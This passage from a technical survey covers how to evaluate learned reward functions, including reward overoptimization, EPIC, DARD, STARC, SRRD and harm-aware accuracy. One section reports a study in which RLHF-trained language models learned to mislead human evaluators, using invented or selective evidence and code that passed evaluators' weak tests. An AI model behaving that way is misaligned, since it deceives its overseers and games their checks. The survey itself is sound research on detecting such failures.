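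*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimization. This approach works best when evaluators can see the true return stop rising and start to fall. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures grew from the earliest checkpoint, so less optimization would have reduced successes along with these failures.

### When people judge both the reward and the policy

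All of these curves require a true reward that does not share the learned reward's mistakes. Human judgments may not meet that condition when they both train the reward and grade the policy. If the judge in the first drawer example approves whenever any drawer is open, the approval rate is the sum of the success and wrong-drawer columns. It rises from 31% to 67% at β = 0.5 and to 100% at β = 0.05, where only 14% of attempts succeed. The approval curve never turns down because the judge makes the same mistake as the reward.

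In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. They trained both with PPO and had the evaluators judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which version they were reading. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

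For the questions, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the other on judgments of similar arguments by people with no time limit. For the programs, the reward was a rule meant to imitate human checking. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only a few simple tests each, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available.

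| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so its figures can't be explained by the trained model failing on different problems. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote.

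When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward as a control, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The optimizer could therefore improve the answers, and the extra persuasion came from the imperfect rewards. The programming result is the weakest, since it rests on ten students and a p-value of 0.049. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might catch more errors. Still, a researcher who saw only the approval figures would have accepted all three rewards, and adding more evaluators of the same kind would have increased confidence in that verdict without correcting it.

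### Scores at several budgets, and failures by type

A single score can't show whether training stopped before or after the peak in true return, so experimenters should report the true return and the learned return at several optimization budgets, including some larger than users are likely to apply. Training steps are a poor scale for comparing methods. KL divergence is also a poor scale, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against learned reward.

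If the true return falls between two checkpoints while the return under the frozen learned reward rises, and both changes exceed sampling error, the reward ranks those two policies in the wrong order, as in the earlier test with retrained policies. A true return that is still rising at the last checkpoint supports the reward only up to that point. If the true return stays level, the reward may just be too flat to learn from.

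The same comparison works between policies trained on different rewards. Over eight drawer runs with each reward, policies trained on the true reward gained 4.5 points more success than those trained on Robometer, yet Robometer gave higher scores to the policies trained on it. The comparison shows that Robometer ranked the two groups wrongly, even though success rose in both and had not started to fall in either.

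Counting each kind of failure separately reveals problems that the success rate hides, and the successes are worth examining too. Over those eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from episodes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With the true reward, such episodes accounted for 3.7 of 14.5 points. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer closed therefore rose by less than half as much with Robometer as with the true reward, a much larger gap than the one in overall success.

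However, someone has to choose the categories, and a kind of failure that nobody anticipated will end up under "other". One remedy is to read or watch the attempts that the learned reward scores highest, since strong optimization favours those, and to add a category for any new kind of failure. If the evaluators share a weakness with the reward, they may still miss the failures. Experimenters therefore need to check at least a sample using a method with different weaknesses, such as a full set of tests, a known answer or an expert with plenty of time.

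## Do direct comparisons of reward functions avoid these errors?

Most of the tests so far involve training a policy, but on a benchmark, where researchers know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. They can't simply subtract one function from the other, because shaping and rescaling change a reward's values without changing how it ranks policies. A useful comparison has to ignore those changes and detect all others.

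### How EPIC cancels shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, as an alternative to the rollout method. It has two stages. The first removes potential shaping from each reward function. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

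Here S and S′ are independent random states, A is a random action, and E means the average over them.

This works because shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the reward for every step out of s. Their average reward also falls by Φ(s), so the formula cancels this change when it subtracts that average. The average for steps out of s′ cancels the γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the overall average removes what is left.

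In the five-state corridor, the step from s3 to s4 earned 1 without shaping and 0 with it. Suppose both reward functions also assign a value to every other pair of states, including jumps the agent can't make. If all states are equally likely, the shaped reward averages 0.819 for steps out of s4, −0.181 for steps out of s3 and 0.131 overall. The formula changes the shaped reward for the step from s3 to s4 to 0 + 0.9 × 0.819 + 0.181 − 0.9 × 0.131 = 0.8. The unshaped reward averages 0.2 from every state, so the same step becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.8. After this transformation, both functions also give −0.2 for every step that doesn't enter s4, so they are identical.

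The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a set of steps that the researcher chooses, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance stays the same.

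EPIC can therefore detect differences that would never show up in a trained policy's behavior. For example, it gives a distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff, although an agent on a dry floor behaves identically under both. EPIC is also fast to compute. For a simple task in which an agent moves along a line, a rough version compared all the rewards in 17 seconds. A rival measure, which searched for the shaped version of one reward that best matched the other, took 31 hours.

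### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the policies that matter. If K is 10, the policies that are optimal for the two rewards never make any step more than ten times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution.

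The bound can be very loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.99, ‖R‖ = 1 and D = 0.1, it allows a regret of 16 × 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 1,600. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. With the same K, γ and ‖R‖, the bound is below 200 only when D is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above about 0.9997. K can also be far larger than 10. If the coverage distribution weights every combination of state, action and next state equally, the theorem guarantees only that K is at most the number of combinations, which is 40,000 for a 10 by 10 grid with four actions.

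The bound also gets looser as the true reward gets larger. Adding 100 to every reward in a task that never ends changes neither the distance nor anyone's regret, but it greatly increases ‖R‖ and so weakens the guarantee. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC for this and argue that a loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst returns a policy could get, since losing 1 point is serious if that gap is only 2 points. They also extend EPIC's guarantee from optimal policies to any change of policy that doesn't lower return under the learned reward, though the bound still depends on the size of the true reward.

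The theorem shows that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, under any dynamics, provided that K stays finite. Experiments would have to determine whether a distance of 0.1 is small enough in practice.

### PointMaze and the false goal

In PointMaze, the adversarial method AIRL trained policies and rewards together. Those policies did well, but new policies trained on the learned rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues measured the EPIC distance from each learned reward to the true one, using steps from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

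| Reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

EPIC assessed all four learned rewards correctly. The regression and preference rewards are close to the true reward, and new policies trained on them succeeded. The AIRL rewards are much further away. The AIRL reward that can depend on actions has a distance above 0.71, so it is negatively correlated with the true reward once shaping is removed.

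This compares two good rewards with two bad ones, so it provides little evidence about finer distinctions. In the maze with the moved wall, for instance, the preference reward trained better policies than the regression reward, even though its distance is larger. Better evidence comes from checkpoints saved during reward learning, where distance and regret rose and fell together.

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, which has a false goal on the far side of the wall, to get a misleadingly small distance from such measures. On random steps, its distance from the true reward is smaller than that of any learned reward. On expert steps, its distance equals the one computed between the true reward and itself. The distance rises to 0.397 on the mixture of expert and random actions, which reaches the false goal more often because the expert actions take the agent around the wall and the random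 ones then take it off course.

New policies trained on Mirage failed, so retraining would have exposed the error that EPIC missed when computed on random or expert steps. Training steers a policy toward high rewards, so it tends to find a false goal, whereas a fixed set of steps includes one only by chance or if someone anticipated it. Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that tests a reward function by its outputs, including the rollout method, is informative only about the steps that occur in the test. They recommend broad coverage of all plausible steps. In other tests they deliberately chose bad coverage, for example by confining the agent to a small area without the goal, and EPIC's ranking of the rewards changed in only one case.

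### Using the dynamics

EPIC's averages include steps that can never happen. In the corridor, 17 of the 25 pairs of states would require an impossible move. A handwritten formula has a sensible value even for these steps, but a learned reward may give almost any value to a step unlike those in its training data. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. They found that the values learned rewards give to such impossible steps could make EPIC ineffective at comparing those rewards.

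Their measure, DARD, replaces the random states with states that could actually come next:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state the agent might reach from s, and S″ is one it might reach from s′. The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. For the corridor step from s1 to s2, S′ is s0 or s2 and S″ is s1 or s3, so one of the four combinations is a jump from s0 to s3. These moves at least stay close to real ones. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in simulation on a navigation task with several agents and on a robot arm. They report that when the rewards were learned, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than other measures did.

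DARD requires a model of the dynamics, and it suits environments whose dynamics will stay roughly the same after the reward has been learned. Wulfe and colleagues also give no bound on regret for it, and Skalse and colleagues construct a case in which DARD assigns a positive distance to two rewards that give every policy the same return. In their example, an agent moves around a loop of three states whatever action it takes. Both rewards are 0 on every possible step and differ only on impossible steps, where one rewards the first action and the other rewards the second.

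### A bound from both sides

STARC, a family of measures, goes further by treating two rewards as equal whenever they rank all policies identically in one particular environment. It therefore has to cancel S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as well as shaping. One version processes the reward like this:

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

S′ is the next state under the real dynamics, and V(s) is the return, under the same reward, of some fixed policy that starts in s. The result is how much return is gained by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, rather than following it from the start. The fixed policy can be any policy, even a random one. The measure then divides each processed reward by its size and takes the distance between the two scaled rewards.

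Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. One reward function gives each outcome a reward of 1, and another gives them rewards of 3 and −1. Both average 1, so STARC gives a distance of 0 between the two functions. EPIC gives a positive distance because the individual rewards differ.

Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the true return lost by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the learned reward. Every such switch loses at most U × (best return − worst return) × distance, and some such switch loses at least L × (best return − worst return) × distance. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the rewards. The upper bound rules out false positives, because a small distance implies a small loss. The lower bound rules out false negatives, because a large distance means that some such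 switch loses a lot of true return.

Training would not necessarily make that harmful change. An agent trained on the reward that swaps states B and C still goes to A, so the user loses nothing. The STARC distance is still positive because switching from B to C would increase that reward but lower the user's reward by 5.

Any two measures with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues do not expect anyone to improve much on STARC. The constant factors still matter, because if U were 50, a distance of 0.02 would be compatible with losing the entire difference between the best and worst returns.

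Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 measures on random environments with 32 states and four actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the processing step above. Scaling the rewards and measuring the distance differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, but one combination of scaling and distance lowered the correlation for EPIC's processing step from 0.778 to 0.052. The environments were small and the rewards were random, so the results don't show how well STARC would do on learned rewards.

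STARC is hard to estimate in a larger environment, as a test on a simulated robot arm showed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, which is enough to choose the best of several rewards. But nobody can use an estimate that puts an equivalent reward at 0.90 to judge whether a learned reward is close enough to be safe. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are inaccurate because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors never cancel.

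### When most steps are missing from the data

A 10 by 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 conceivable combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce at most 400, and a sample may lack some of those too. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that missing steps distort EPIC. The usual estimate of its averages divides the sum of the recorded rewards by the number of steps that full data would contain, so each missing step counts as a reward of 0. In a simulation with eight states, they shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways and applied EPIC's processing to the reward for one step each time. The result should always have been the same, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with full data to 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

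Their own measure, SRRD, takes its averages over states that follow one another in the recorded data. These averages leave some potentials uncancelled, so SRRD adds four more to remove them. Tests on 20 by 20 grids compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it, so the distance should have been close to 0, and SRRD came closest. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation that did nothing to remove shaping.

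Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove that SRRD's upper bound on the error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. This supports SRRD less strongly than it seems to, because they define the error relative to the number of terms in each formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so the definition alone could account for the factor of two. The proof also assumes that the data contain nearly all the steps that follow the environment's natural order.

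In a more practical test, they used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. With game scores from the strategy game StarCraft II, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for plain correlation. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24. But this test doesn't measure how well a distance predicts what a user would lose by optimizing the wrong reward.

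SRRD and DARD take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 recorded steps and 1,000 samples for the averages, they need on the order of a billion operations, while EPIC needs on the order of a million. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because it needs the return of a policy from every state. Estimating those returns can take as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider this manageable because the policy never changes and a neural network can learn its returns from samples.

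### One environment or all of them

A distance between reward functions can't give tight guarantees for one environment and also cover every change in dynamics. Where the agent's actions have no effect, even a completely wrong reward causes no regret, so a positive distance computed without the dynamics can't guarantee regret in every environment. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the dynamics, so the bound applies only to those dynamics.

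In the example with u and v, STARC's distance of 0 is correct while both outcomes are equally likely, but it doesn't show that the two rewards stop being equivalent when the probabilities change. EPIC's positive distance reflects that difference, but it is also positive for a user whose environment never changes, for whom the difference doesn't matter.

Skalse and colleagues answer that a researcher who cares about a new environment can compute STARC with the new dynamics. This works if someone can specify or sample those dynamics in advance. If not, EPIC has an advantage because it can use steps that are impossible in training but might become possible later, such as crossing the place where a wall used to stand. The choice of measure therefore depends on which changes are plausible. A researcher who uses EPIC can choose a coverage distribution that includes the steps those changes would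 allow and excludes steps that would remain impossible, such as a home robot teleporting.

### Stand-ins and small average errors

Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest a stand-in, such as a reward fitted to a very large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But establishing the 0.05 requires access to the true reward. If the stand-in and the learned reward both come from judges who make the same mistakes, the distance between them will be small even though both are wrong.

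When there is no stand-in either, Gleave and colleagues propose using distances to group rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They consider a large group more likely to be right because several methods reached a similar result, but this agreement is evidence only to the extent that the methods are independent.

A learned reward can also have a low average error on test data and still lead to a large regret. Suppose it is exactly right except on one harmful kind of step, which has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 1. If this step makes up one in 10,000 of the test data, the average error is 0.0002. With γ = 0.99, a policy that repeats the step forever has a return of 100 under the learned reward and −100 under the true one. If another policy has a true return of 50, the regret is 150.

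More generally, suppose the average error is ε and a policy never makes any step more than K times as often as it occurs in the test data. Its returns under the two rewards can then differ by up to Kε/(1 − γ). In the example, K is 10,000 and the difference is 200, which equals this limit. More test data from the same source won't reduce K, and training tends to increase it by steering the policy towards whatever scores highest. Skalse and colleagues object to test sets for this reason. Fluri and colleagues (2025), whom Shang and colleagues cite on the dangers of imperfect rewards, conclude that low training error does not guarantee low regret. EPIC has the same problem because its bound also contains K.

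### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Researchers seldom compute any of these distances for language models. They mostly use ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above all the rejected ones. It can be computed from people's choices without knowing the true reward. On RewardBench 2, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well but predicted the results of training poorly.

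Shang and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by counting only errors that are likely to affect training. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 to the preferred answer and 0.4 to a rejected one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. But if the policy's own answers average 0.5, both scores are below average, so training will generally make both answers rarer and their order hardly matters. Their metric, harm-aware accuracy, leaves out a mistake whenever all the rejected answers score below the policy's initial average. For a weaker policy with an average of 0.35, the same mistake would count, because training would at first make the rejected answer more common.

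They tested this with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained every language model on every reward model three times and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by the gain in true reward, and compared the rankings. Harm-aware accuracy usually matched the ranking by gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

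All the correlations were below 0.4, though, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be clearly different from zero, so these measures may have had no predictive value for any one language model. The case for harm-aware accuracy rests on the pattern across experiments, since similar trends appeared with a second set of prompts, with a different stand-in for the true reward, and when a GPT model judged the trained policies.

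Coverage mattered here too, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set did. Shang and colleagues also suspect that rankings limit any such measure, because they don't show how much better one answer is than another.

### Should the test depend on the policy?

Harm-aware accuracy gives the same reward model a different score for each language model. Shang and colleagues consider this desirable, since a reward that works for one policy may fail for another. They criticize EPIC and STARC for ignoring how reward errors affect optimization. For example, the corridor rewards with and without shaping have an EPIC distance of 0, although one is much easier to learn from. Both distances are designed to ignore shaping and scale, so they also discard much of what makes a reward easy to learn from.

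Researchers who want a test without a policy have a different use in mind. Gleave and colleagues want benchmarks that need little compute and results that remain informative in untested environments. Skalse and colleagues add that a score from a training run doesn't help prove anything about a method. A score that changes with the policy can't serve either purpose. Someone who plans to reuse a reward with a stronger optimizer needs to know how it scores behaviour that the present policy never shows, but harm-aware accuracy is designed to discount errors that the present policy would not act on.

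One kind of test estimates a reward function's fidelity and the other its usefulness, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A researcher choosing a reward model for a single training run should prefer a test that takes the policy into account. For a reward function that other people will reuse, fidelity should come first, because users can often repair a poor scale or unhelpful shaping, but no optimizer can correct a wrong preference between outcomes. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC alongside the results of trained policies.

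Policy-independent comparisons are harder to apply to language models than policy-based ones. Their guarantees require coverage of the answers an optimal policy would give, and the number of possible answers is enormous. The experiments that support EPIC and its successors come mainly from grids, games and simulated robots, where researchers could compute the true reward for any step they chose.
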